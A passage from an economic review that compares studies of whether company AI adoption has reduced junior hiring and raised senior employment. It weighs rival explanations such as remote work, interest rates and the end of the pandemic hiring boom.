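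This error could hide a link with income as easily as create a false one, depending on which languages the software handles badly. Its effect would also depend on whether the researchers identify adoption from the parent's advertisements or the affiliate's. A Canadian parent with an office in Riyadh, for example, may advertise in English in Canada and in Arabic in Saudi Arabia.

Uneven coverage of employment records could also distort comparisons between countries. Where few people keep online career profiles, those who do may be mostly young, English-speaking graduates at international companies. Their records would represent an office's staff poorly, and having fewer records would make the country's estimate less precise. If coverage is thinner in poorer countries, their estimates will vary more widely around the true effect, and fewer will be clearly different from zero, even if AI affects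 junior jobs equally everywhere.

Multinationals also put different kinds of work in different countries. A software company may keep a sales office in London, an engineering center in Poland and a call center in the Philippines. If AI reduces junior employment mainly in sales support, the London office will lose more juniors, and the loss will look like an effect of Britain's higher income. A researcher could check this by comparing only offices that do the same work, although some countries would then have very few offices to compare.

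The kinds of work each country does could also produce the opposite pattern. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, argues that low-cost AI could undercut India, the Philippines and other countries that sell services abroad. A call center that handles routine queries for foreign customers has a lot of junior work that AI could take over, even though local wages are low. If Leigh is right, some of the deepest junior losses may eventually come in poorer countries.

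Foreign affiliates differ from typical employers in every country. The slides *AI Diffusion Within Multinationals* show that multinationals were more likely to use machine learning than both single-site and multi-site domestic firms. The gap between a foreign affiliate and a typical local employer is probably wider in poorer countries, where more people work on farms or in small informal businesses. AI's effect on national workforces may therefore vary more between countries than its effect on these affiliates.

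### What other comparisons between countries find

The closest match to the new result in earlier research is for Britain. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) reports that Klein Teeselink's 2025 study found employment reductions concentrated in junior positions and caused by reduced hiring. That study examined firms and occupations by their exposure to AI rather than their adoption of it, so it did not simply repeat the new study's calculation. But it shares an author with the new study, and neither can show whether Britain is unusual.

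Bagnoli and colleagues compared the United States with the European Union, using the same method and kind of data for both. Their online résumé data from Revelio Labs covered 3,907 large firms in the United States and 2,150 in the EU before further filtering. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and compared employment in the most and least exposed fifths within the same company and month. This removes the effects of anything that affects a whole company at once, such as a fall in sales.

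| Change from October 2022 to October 2025 | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level employment, all occupations | −8.1% | −8.6% |
| Junior-level employment, all occupations | −6.4% | −7.2% |
| Entry-level, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior-level, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed | −4.0% | −5.3% |

The table separates "entry level" from "junior level", the next step up in Revelio's classification. At each level, the fall is similar in the United States and Europe, even though *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large gaps in AI adoption between the two regions. If a region's overall adoption rate determined how many junior jobs it lost, the falls should differ more.

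The similarity may be partly due to the choice of companies. Bick and colleagues found that differences in workers' demographics and the mix of firms account for an important share of the adoption gaps. Bagnoli and colleagues include only large firms, which removes part of that difference. Companies with more than 300 positions in both regions appear in both datasets, and their American and European offices may well follow the same staffing policy. The comparison is also weak evidence about the link with income, because both regions are rich.

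The measure of exposure is another reason for caution. Bagnoli and colleagues score each task by the tone of news coverage about AI and weight it by its share of the working day. The scores correlate at only 0.58 with a standard measure based on expert ratings.

The EU and the United States differed most clearly just above the junior level, where employment of associates grew by 17.2% in the EU and 10.3% in the United States. Among customer service representatives, associate growth was statistically significant in the EU but not in the United States. Countries may therefore differ more in how many associate jobs they add than in how many junior jobs they lose. The difference could also be unrelated to AI, because most of the growth in associate jobs in exposed occupations disappeared once the researchers controlled for company-wide changes.

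Growth among the most senior workers in highly exposed roles disappeared in the same way in both regions. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that senior employment at AI adopters shifted toward exposed occupations, but this comparison does not show such a shift among large firms in general. It does not separate adopters from other companies, so it could miss a shift limited to adopters.

Some rich and highly digitized countries show little sign of an effect. Bagnoli and colleagues cite a study of the whole Finnish population by Kauhanen and colleagues (2024), which found no statistically detectable difference in employment or wages between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Leigh reports that studies from Denmark and Australia found little evidence that AI caused weak entry-level hiring, and the shortfall Bonin and colleagues found at Danish adopters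 was confined to small firms. High income and good infrastructure are evidently not enough to cause large losses of junior jobs across a whole economy, at least in the first few years.

The 35-country European study also examined whether early AI adoption had led workers to report losing old tasks or gaining new ones, and found no clearly detectable effect. Workers may not notice gradual changes, and their answers can't reveal jobs that employers never advertised. But if adoption had already transformed tasks in the most digitized countries, the survey should have picked up at least some of that change.

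## What other studies of AI-adopting companies find

Four studies released or revised in 2026 measure AI use at individual companies, so they test the 41-country result more directly than comparisons between countries do. They mostly find that companies hire fewer junior or young workers, but their findings on total employment differ. The two that track senior workers separately found no clear effect on the number of senior workers, whereas growth in senior employment is the largest change Chandar and Klein Teeselink report.

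A fifth study contradicts even the finding on juniors. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found that American companies that spent heavily on AI grew faster afterward and added entry-level workers too. The three researchers work for Ramp, which processes business payments, and the data company Revelio Labs.

| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Compared with | Junior workers | Senior workers or all staff |
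|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger: US, 2015 to early 2025 | Firms that advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work | Firms with no such advertisement | Employment down 9% after six quarters | Senior employment kept to its earlier trend |
| Bonin and colleagues: Denmark, to late 2025 | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | Firms in the same industry that reported no AI use | Sharper fall among young graduates | All staff 11% below earlier path |
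| Raymond and Dillon: multinationals, 2021 to mid-2025 | Firms that bought GitHub Copilot | Firms whose contract review came later | Hiring of junior software engineers down 40% | No detectable change in technical headcount |
| Bergeaud and colleagues: France | Firms that reported intensive AI use | Other French firms | Fewer permanent hires of young people in AI-exposed occupations | No significant difference in all staff |
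| Kharazian and colleagues: US, 2021 to early 2026 | Firms that paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months running | Firms in the same spending group that adopted later | Entry-level employment up 12% at heavy spenders | All staff up 10% at heavy spenders |

### Fewer junior hires

Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 199 million American job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". They then used a language model to identify about 132,000 postings for workers who would put generative AI to use in the company's work. They counted any firm with at least one such posting as an adopter. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms had qualified, which was less than 4% of the firms but 16% of employment in the data.

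From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms. It began to fall behind in early 2023 and was about 9% lower six quarters later. When Hosseini and Lichtinger measured from each firm's first posting instead, the fall began about two quarters afterward and reached 8% after eight quarters. Both declines are much larger than the 3% fall in the 41-country study. This may be because a company that recruits someone to integrate AI has made a bigger commitment than one that only expects a new employee to use a chatbot.

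Junior hiring fell in a narrower set of jobs at firms that bought GitHub Copilot. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%, but they found no general shift away from juniors across technical jobs. They estimate that junior hiring fell in the four technical roles with the most coding and rose in the four with the least, though the estimates for individual roles are imprecise. The share of junior technical recruits who started in the coding-heavy roles was 72% before adoption and an estimated 52% with Copilot. At these firms, AI seems to have reduced demand for beginners who mainly write code rather than for beginners in general.

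The estimate that adoption cut technical hiring by 29% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%. A simpler comparison, between all firms that had reached their contract review and firms still waiting for theirs, provides better evidence. Technical hiring was 7.6% lower a year after the review, a statistically significant difference. The 29% estimate comes from dividing that difference by the review's modest effect on adoption, which enlarged both the estimate and its margin of error.

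Bonin and colleagues found independent support in Danish wage records. At companies that adopted AI, the number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend. That group includes newly hired senior staff, so the figure isn't a measure of junior jobs, but they also found a sharper fall in employment among young university graduates. Hosseini and Lichtinger, Raymond and Dillon, and Kharazian and colleagues all rely on online career profiles collected by Revelio Labs. The Danish data come from actual wage payments, so gaps in those profiles can't explain the Danish result.

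The French evidence on young people is less direct. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But the figure comes from comparing occupations, so it doesn't show that the companies using AI are hiring fewer young people.

Kharazian and colleagues found a 12% rise in entry-level jobs at companies that spend heavily on AI, while Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9% fall in junior jobs at companies that adopted it. Both studies cover American firms, over periods that overlap by several years. Both also count the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels as junior, so the way they measure junior employment can't explain the different results. The cause is more likely to be which firms they count as adopters, or which firms they compare the adopters with.

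### Senior and total employment

Senior employment at the American adopters had been growing faster than at other firms since 2015. This continued after 2022 but did not speed up, so Hosseini and Lichtinger don't attribute the growth to generative AI.

A study with a shorter record could mistake a trend that began before adoption for an effect of AI, and the 41-country data begin only in January 2021. Suppose that adopters' senior employment gains two percentage points a year on other firms', both before and after adoption. Its average lead would then be about five points larger in January 2023 to March 2026 than in 2021 and 2022, even if AI had no effect. An event study should show a trend this strong in the quarters before adoption, if the estimates for those quarters are reasonably precise.

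Firms that bought Copilot did not detectably change how many experienced software engineers they hired, but the engineers they hired had more experience and education. After a contract review, the experienced engineers whom firms hired had finished their first degree 1.3 years earlier on average and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a graduate degree. External hires for these jobs fell by about 13%, while the number of jobs filled by people already at the firm did not change significantly. Raymond and Dillon's findings support the idea that AI makes experience more valuable, but not the idea that companies respond by employing a larger number of experienced people.

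The findings differ most clearly on total employment. The 11% shortfall at Danish adopters is relative to their earlier path, so they didn't necessarily shrink. A firm that had been growing by 5% a year would have 16% more staff after three years on its old path. At 11% below that path, it would still have about 3% more staff than at the start.

The Danish result also doesn't mean that jobs disappeared from the economy. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, thinks workers who might have joined the adopters found jobs elsewhere. If some of them took jobs at the non-adopters in the comparison, the gap between the two groups overstates how much adopters cut back.

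The French study found no significant difference in total employment, but it could have missed a real one. Bonin and colleagues repeated their own analysis with annual company accounts, the kind of data most adoption studies use. The resulting range was roughly −8% to +5%, too wide to show whether employment had fallen or risen.

The finding that Copilot didn't change technical headcount has the same weakness. A year after their contract review, firms had 1.6% fewer technical workers than firms still waiting for theirs, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The review raised adoption by only about 19 percentage points, so the implied effect on firms that adopted because of it is about five times as large, a fall of around 8%. By the same rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than 20% to a rise of about 10%, so they can't rule out the Danish decline or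 the modest growth in the 41-country study.

### Whether company size explains the conflict

Company size is the most obvious possible explanation for the different results. Employment at Danish adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers fell about 15% below its earlier trend by late 2025, while employment at larger adopters stayed on trend. The Copilot and 41-country studies cover multinationals, so all three results could be right if AI reduces total employment mainly at small firms.

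Research on large companies is broadly consistent with this. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tracks headcount at some of the largest American companies from 2016 to 2025 and reports no large-scale contraction so far, though it doesn't estimate what headcount would have been without AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which classifies research on companies' AI use, lists a study by Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) of firms in the European Union and the United States. They found that AI adoption raised labor productivity by about 4%, with the gains concentrated in large firms. Companies that gain more from AI have more reason to expand, which could offset some of the jobs they no longer need.

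Raymond and Dillon suggest that small or young firms may reorganize their work sooner because they have fewer departments to coordinate. But they point out that such firms might respond to cheaper software by producing more and hiring more technical staff, so there is no strong reason to expect small firms in particular to shrink.

The Danish split by firm size is also new. In June 2026, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler presented slides on an earlier version of the research (*Prompting Change*, 2026), which showed an 8% fall in employment over two years. They reported "the same qualitative pattern" when they gave firms with more employees more weight. If large adopters stayed on trend, that weighting should have made the decline much smaller. It may have, since the phrase doesn't rule that out, but it is too early to treat 100 employees as a settled dividing line.

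Even if the split holds, it explains only part of the conflict. Employment at large Danish adopters stayed on trend, whereas Chandar and Klein Teeselink report suggestive evidence of growth. The large Danish firms also shifted employment away from AI-exposed occupations, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink found senior employment shifting toward them. These shifts could be compatible if, in Denmark, those occupations lost more junior jobs than they gained senior ones.

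It's also unclear whether the size of the local office or of the whole company matters for a multinational. A 60-person sales office in Copenhagen is small by the Danish measure, but its software, budget and hiring policy may come from a parent company with 20,000 employees. Chandar and Klein Teeselink could test this by comparing small and large affiliates of similar parents.

### Whether the adoption measure or the period explains it

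The studies that identify adopters from surveys found lower or unchanged employment. The two studies with signs of growth, the 41-country study and the one by Kharazian and colleagues, identify adopters from job advertisements or spending. This may be partly because growing companies advertise more jobs and buy more software, which makes them more likely to be counted as adopters.

There are exceptions among both advertisement-based and survey-based studies. Hosseini and Lichtinger used job advertisements and found no extra growth among senior workers. *From the firm- to the application-level* also lists a French study by Aghion and colleagues (2025), who used an official survey and found higher employment at firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020. Those firms adopted AI before ChatGPT, so the technology was different, but the study shows that surveys don't always produce a negative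 result.

A more specific problem with the spending measure is that growing firms are more likely to be classed as high-intensity adopters, even if they use AI no more than other firms. Kharazian and colleagues add up a firm's AI spending over its first three months of adoption, divide it by the number of employees in the month before adoption, and call the top third of firms high-intensity adopters. Suppose that two firms each start with 50 employees and buy a $40 monthly subscription for everyone. The first stays the same size and spends $40 a month per original employee. The second grows to 75 people as it adopts AI and spends $60, so it is more likely to land in the high-intensity group, although both use AI equally.

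Comparing these firms with later high-intensity adopters doesn't fully solve the problem. The later adopters may also qualify because of a growth spurt, but theirs hasn't happened yet. A young company that has just raised money from investors might start paying for AI and hire 20 people in the same quarter, and the comparison would make the hiring look like an effect of AI. It is hard to say how much of the 10% growth arises this way. The gap in employment kept widening over the following two years. A single burst of hiring wouldn't produce that, but a start-up that was already growing fast would.

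Researchers can check measures based on job advertisements against what workers say about their jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger examined 18 million job descriptions from people's online profiles. After ChatGPT's release, the share mentioning generative AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms. The firms they classed as adopters therefore probably use AI more, though some other firms may also use it without advertising for anyone to introduce it.

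The surveys also compare different groups of firms. The Danish study compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that reported no AI use, while the French study compares intensive users with all other firms. In a separate Banque de France survey, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Many of the other firms in the French comparison may therefore use AI as well, which would make a difference between the two groups harder to find.

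Timing explains some differences in the size of the effects but not in their direction. The Copilot estimates cover the first year after a contract review, when a hiring slowdown has had little time to reduce headcount. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the same slowdown would lower technical headcount at reviewed firms by about 3.5% after roughly two years. The Danish study and the spending-based study followed firms for longer, to late 2025 and early 2026. Both found effects that grew over time, but in opposite directions.

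Two Danish studies also disagree, though they cover much the same period. Humlum and Vestergaard used records up to December 2024 and found no effect on earnings or hours at firms that adopted chatbots. By then, the adopters in the central bank's study were already about 6% below their earlier path. The choice of workers may explain this better than the dates do. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, and people who already have jobs can keep the same pay and hours while their employer stops hiring. Both studies found no effect on wages.

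### Whether the method explains it

Researchers can get opposite results from the same companies and data depending on which comparison they choose. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release. Technical hiring at the adopters fell by 10.1% relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. AI therefore seems to destroy jobs if we look at hiring and create them if we look at headcount. (The 6.7% matches the 41-country figure for seniors by coincidence.)

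Both came largely from a hiring boom in 2021, before the business version of Copilot came out in January 2023. Future adopters had recruited more heavily than other firms during the boom, so their hiring had further to fall afterward. But most of those recruits stayed, which kept headcount high. Raymond and Dillon got a more credible estimate only when they used the contract reviews, whose dates had nothing to do with the boom.

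The same boom could distort the Danish result in the other direction. Bonin and colleagues estimate each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measure how far the firm departs from it. If adopters grew by 6% a year in those two years and non-adopters by 2%, and a slowdown then halved both rates, adopters would be about 8% below trend after three years and non-adopters about 3% below. The slowdown alone would create a gap of about five points that looked like an effect of AI.

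In the Danish data, adopters' employment fell 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations, compared with 7% in other occupations, which makes it less likely that a general slowdown explains the whole decline. But software jobs are highly exposed to AI and also had an unusually strong boom, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of the slowdown. Bonin and colleagues don't claim to have found a causal effect. They think a firm's use of AI and its employment probably both follow from a broader strategy.

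Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same company avoids much of this problem, because a boom or slump that changes both groups by the same percentage cancels out. Hosseini and Lichtinger also made this comparison and found that junior employment fell by about 9% relative to senior employment after six quarters. In the 41-country study, a 3% fall for juniors and a 6.7% rise for seniors imply the same relative fall of about 9% (0.97 ÷ 1.067 = 0.91). The two results agree closely, though this is partly luck because the studies cover different companies and periods.

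The studies differ on how fast adopters would have grown without AI. If junior and senior employment at the adopters' affiliates both grew by an extra 6.7% for reasons unrelated to AI, removing that growth from the 41-country result would leave no change for seniors and a 9% fall for juniors, almost exactly what Hosseini and Lichtinger found. If AI caused the extra growth, the original figures stand. But even a large adjustment for growth wouldn't produce a shift toward senior workers in Kharazian and colleagues' results, because entry-level employment at the companies they studied rose slightly faster than total employment.

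## Whether something other than AI explains the fall in junior jobs

In the years around ChatGPT's release, remote work spread, a hiring boom ended and interest rates rose steeply. Any of these could have led employers to hire fewer beginners. Economists have tested these explanations mainly against research that compares occupations by their exposure to AI, especially the American payroll study that Chandar co-wrote.

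### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout. They divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure and count the workers of each age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore have about 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had grown at the same rate as the others.

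Total employment at the same firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a steep fall among them barely affects the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can therefore find a large gap for young workers without finding widespread job losses.

The 19% figure can be calculated without a statistical model, but treating it as an effect of AI means assuming that young employment in fields such as software and construction would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 13% decline in the first version of the study, which came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. By the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four percentage points rather than six.

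From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, and the confidence interval includes zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference, but it is safest to read the payroll result as describing white-collar industries.

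Government employment records offer some support. The Census Bureau working paper *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) sorts combinations of state and industry by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are similar in some other way. The table shows how far employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

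| Held constant | Gap for ages 22 to 25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Of the three controls, education makes by far the largest difference. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and students whose education the pandemic disrupted may have been less well prepared for them. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. They also found a gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so weaker graduates can't be the whole explanation. With all three controls, though, the data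 are compatible with no gap.

### Remote work

Beginners need more help than experienced colleagues, and it is harder to help someone who works from home. Lambert and Schindler build a model in which each junior takes up some of a senior's time and may later become a senior. If remote work makes supervision more costly or slows learning, the company in the model gives a smaller share of its vacancies to juniors. They cite a study in which working near colleagues increased the feedback engineers received by 18.3%.

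The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because they fall largely on the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both remote work and AI exposure, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Research that measures only AI exposure may therefore attribute some of the effect of remote work to AI.

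Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They measured remote work by the share of an occupation's postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least some days at home, and AI exposure by a standard score. They estimated the effect of each measure separately and then put both into one regression, which in effect compares occupations that differ in one but not the other.

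The figures below show the change in the junior share of new hires from 2023 onward, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

| Comparison | Remote work alone | Remote work, both included | AI exposure alone | AI exposure, both included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations by state or region | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupation groups within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

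Remote work keeps 84% of its estimated effect in both rows, while AI exposure keeps only about 30%. Lambert and Schindler also looked at the share of job postings open to people with three years' experience or less. There, the estimate for AI exposure changed sign once they included remote work.

A standard formula shows where the rest of the apparent AI effect went:

$$b_{\text{AI}} \approx \beta_{\text{AI}} + \rho\,\beta_{\text{remote}}$$

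Here $b_{\text{AI}}$ is the estimate for AI exposure alone, the two $\beta$ terms are the estimates with both exposures included, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two exposures in the regression. The first row of the table implies a $\rho$ of about 0.66. The formula gives −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42), or −1.35, almost exactly the −1.34 in the table. If the joint regression is right, remote work accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.3 points that AI exposure seemed to explain.

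Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022. From 2023, these firms shifted away from junior hires and low-experience vacancies by about 1.0 to 1.3 points more than firms with similar exposure that hadn't offered it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, but they had no comparable data on which firms used AI, so they couldn't run the same test for AI.

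The two exposure measures may also differ in quality. The remote-work measure reflects what employers offered, while the AI measure reflects what the technology could do in principle. Lambert and Schindler simulated a case in which AI caused the entire decline and its exposure score contained as much random noise as information. The effect was wrongly attributed to remote work at a rate of only 4.8%. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but an exposure score can also be wrong systematically, for example by counting tasks that companies don't yet trust AI to do.

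The payroll data suggest that remote work doesn't explain most of the AI gap. Holding remote work constant reduced the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap among jobs that are hard to do from home, including AI-exposed ones such as bank teller and file clerk. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

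They attribute the disagreement to the data. Lambert and Schindler count hires from online career profiles and classify roles as junior using job titles and work histories, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records and identify junior workers by age. The choice of countries can't explain much of the disagreement, because remote work also predicted fewer junior hires in the United States alone. Remote work probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring, but comparisons of occupations can't yet show how much.

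### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. They point out that almost half of the fall in young employment among software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with the privacy and security assurances that companies wanted, until that August.

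Job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for expansion, and Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to them. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

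They also show how a general slowdown can look like a problem specific to young people. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. Everyone gets a year older and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move into them.

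If AI were replacing beginners in particular, junior vacancies should have fallen more than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet examined 238 million American postings and found that junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that junior postings stabilized sooner.

This seriously challenges the idea that AI has shifted demand toward senior workers, but postings and hires may have moved differently. Lambert and Schindler report that the junior share of new hires fell to 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level in all four of their countries. Their postings data, which come from the same supplier as Iscenko and Curto Millet's, also show that low-experience vacancies fell in exposed occupations relative to other occupations. The two postings results could both be right if junior vacancies moved in line with senior ones in exposed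 occupations but rose relative to them elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that holding interest-rate sensitivity constant leaves the gap almost unchanged, at 17.8 points. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and gives most weight to industries that produce goods, such as construction. They acknowledge that it may not capture well how the 2022 increases affected office work. Their results were also similar when they left out technology firms or computer occupations, a useful check because those employers had hired heavily during the pandemic.

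They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a cut in hiring takes years to work through an age group. Suppose everyone enters an occupation at 22, and employers cut entry by 20% in 2022 and keep it at that level. The group aged 22 to 25 will be 5% smaller after one year, 10% smaller after two and 20% smaller after four. So a single lasting cut in 2022 could produce a gap that was still growing in 2026. Interest rates don't explain as easily why hiring in exposed jobs apparently didn't recover once rates came down.

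The end of the hiring boom explains more of the early decline than the later one. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The remaining 17 took relative employment well below where it was in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

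A weak job market can still hurt beginners most, because they don't already have jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes their difficulties to companies hiring and dismissing few people. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) considers five possible causes of young workers' worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025. The decline in overall job openings accounted for the largest share, while demand for AI-related jobs accounted for a smaller but meaningful share, particularly among new graduates.

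*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports that American employers shifted their postings away from AI-exposed jobs only after the third quarter of 2023, about when business versions of chatbots arrived. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the later decline in junior jobs than of the decline in the first few months, unless employers were already cutting back in anticipation of AI.

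Other possible causes, such as higher interest rates or remote work, also don't obviously explain why employment of young workers fell most in the exposed occupations where AI automates more work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this automation from conversations with the chatbot Claude. For each additional standard deviation of automation, employment fell by about 10% among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4% among those aged 26 to 30, and barely changed among workers over 40. However, occupations with more automation could also differ in other ways.

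### Why graduate unemployment didn't jump

New graduates should be among the first to notice if companies stop hiring beginners. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They chose these months because graduates enter the job market then, and in earlier years their unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

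Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 25 compared with previous summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was related to remote work.

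This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual decline since 2023. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, when AI may already have been reducing junior hiring. Graduate unemployment rose by 1.6 percentage points over three years to reach 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

A further change as large as the one in the payroll study would also be hard to see in unemployment figures. The gap in that study widened by four points in about a year, and the exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in its sample, so the additional shortfall is roughly 2% of young workers, some of whom would have found other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the monthly survey Fairlie and Wu use is very noisy for small groups of workers.

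But if many graduates were settling for less skilled work, the share of them in jobs that don't require a degree should have risen. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that this share has risen only slightly over three years and remains below its 2017 level. The institute concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weakness in the job market.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and in Germany nevertheless see AI as part of the explanation. The Dallas Fed used the same monthly survey and found that the employment share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. In another Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. The ifo Institute's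 *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations but stable employment overall. These results fit a modest effect on beginners better than a general loss of jobs.

### Whether the same causes could produce the 41-country result

Lambert and Schindler criticize research that infers AI's effect from occupation scores, and they exempt studies that use other measures. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* compares affiliates of companies that have adopted AI with affiliates of companies that haven't, so another cause could explain its results only if that cause affected the adopters' affiliates more.

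Higher interest rates are the least likely of the three to explain the fall in junior jobs. Two foreign-owned offices in the same city face the same local rates, though their parent companies may carry different debts. A parent with plenty of cash could keep investing in both AI and staff while a heavily indebted competitor cut back. That might explain faster growth at adopters, but not why they had fewer juniors than the controls. Weaker preparation among graduates is also unlikely to be the cause, since the two offices recruit from the same universities.

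The hiring boom is a better candidate because the people hired during it eventually get promoted. Suppose an affiliate has 29 juniors and 71 seniors, and one of the juniors is an extra recruit from 2021. If that person becomes a senior and the affiliate doesn't hire a replacement, junior employment falls by 3.4% and senior employment rises by 1.4%. The boom could then account for the entire 3% fall in junior employment, but only about a fifth of the 6.7% rise in senior employment. For this to be true, adopters' affiliates must have taken on more extra juniors than the controls did, which a researcher could check by comparing the two groups' staff in 2021 and 2022.

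Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. A parent company can introduce both remote work and AI across its foreign offices, and remote work could produce both the fall in junior jobs and the rise in senior ones. In Lambert and Schindler's four countries, junior hires from 2023 were 12% to 26% below their earlier average, while senior hires were 5% to 21% above it. Their model predicts that remote work would cause a shift of this kind, though it may not have caused all of it.

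The shift of senior workers toward AI-exposed occupations doesn't rule out remote work as an explanation either. Occupations that are more exposed to AI also tend to be easier to do from home, so a company hiring more experienced people for jobs they can do from home would also appear to be moving toward AI-exposed work.

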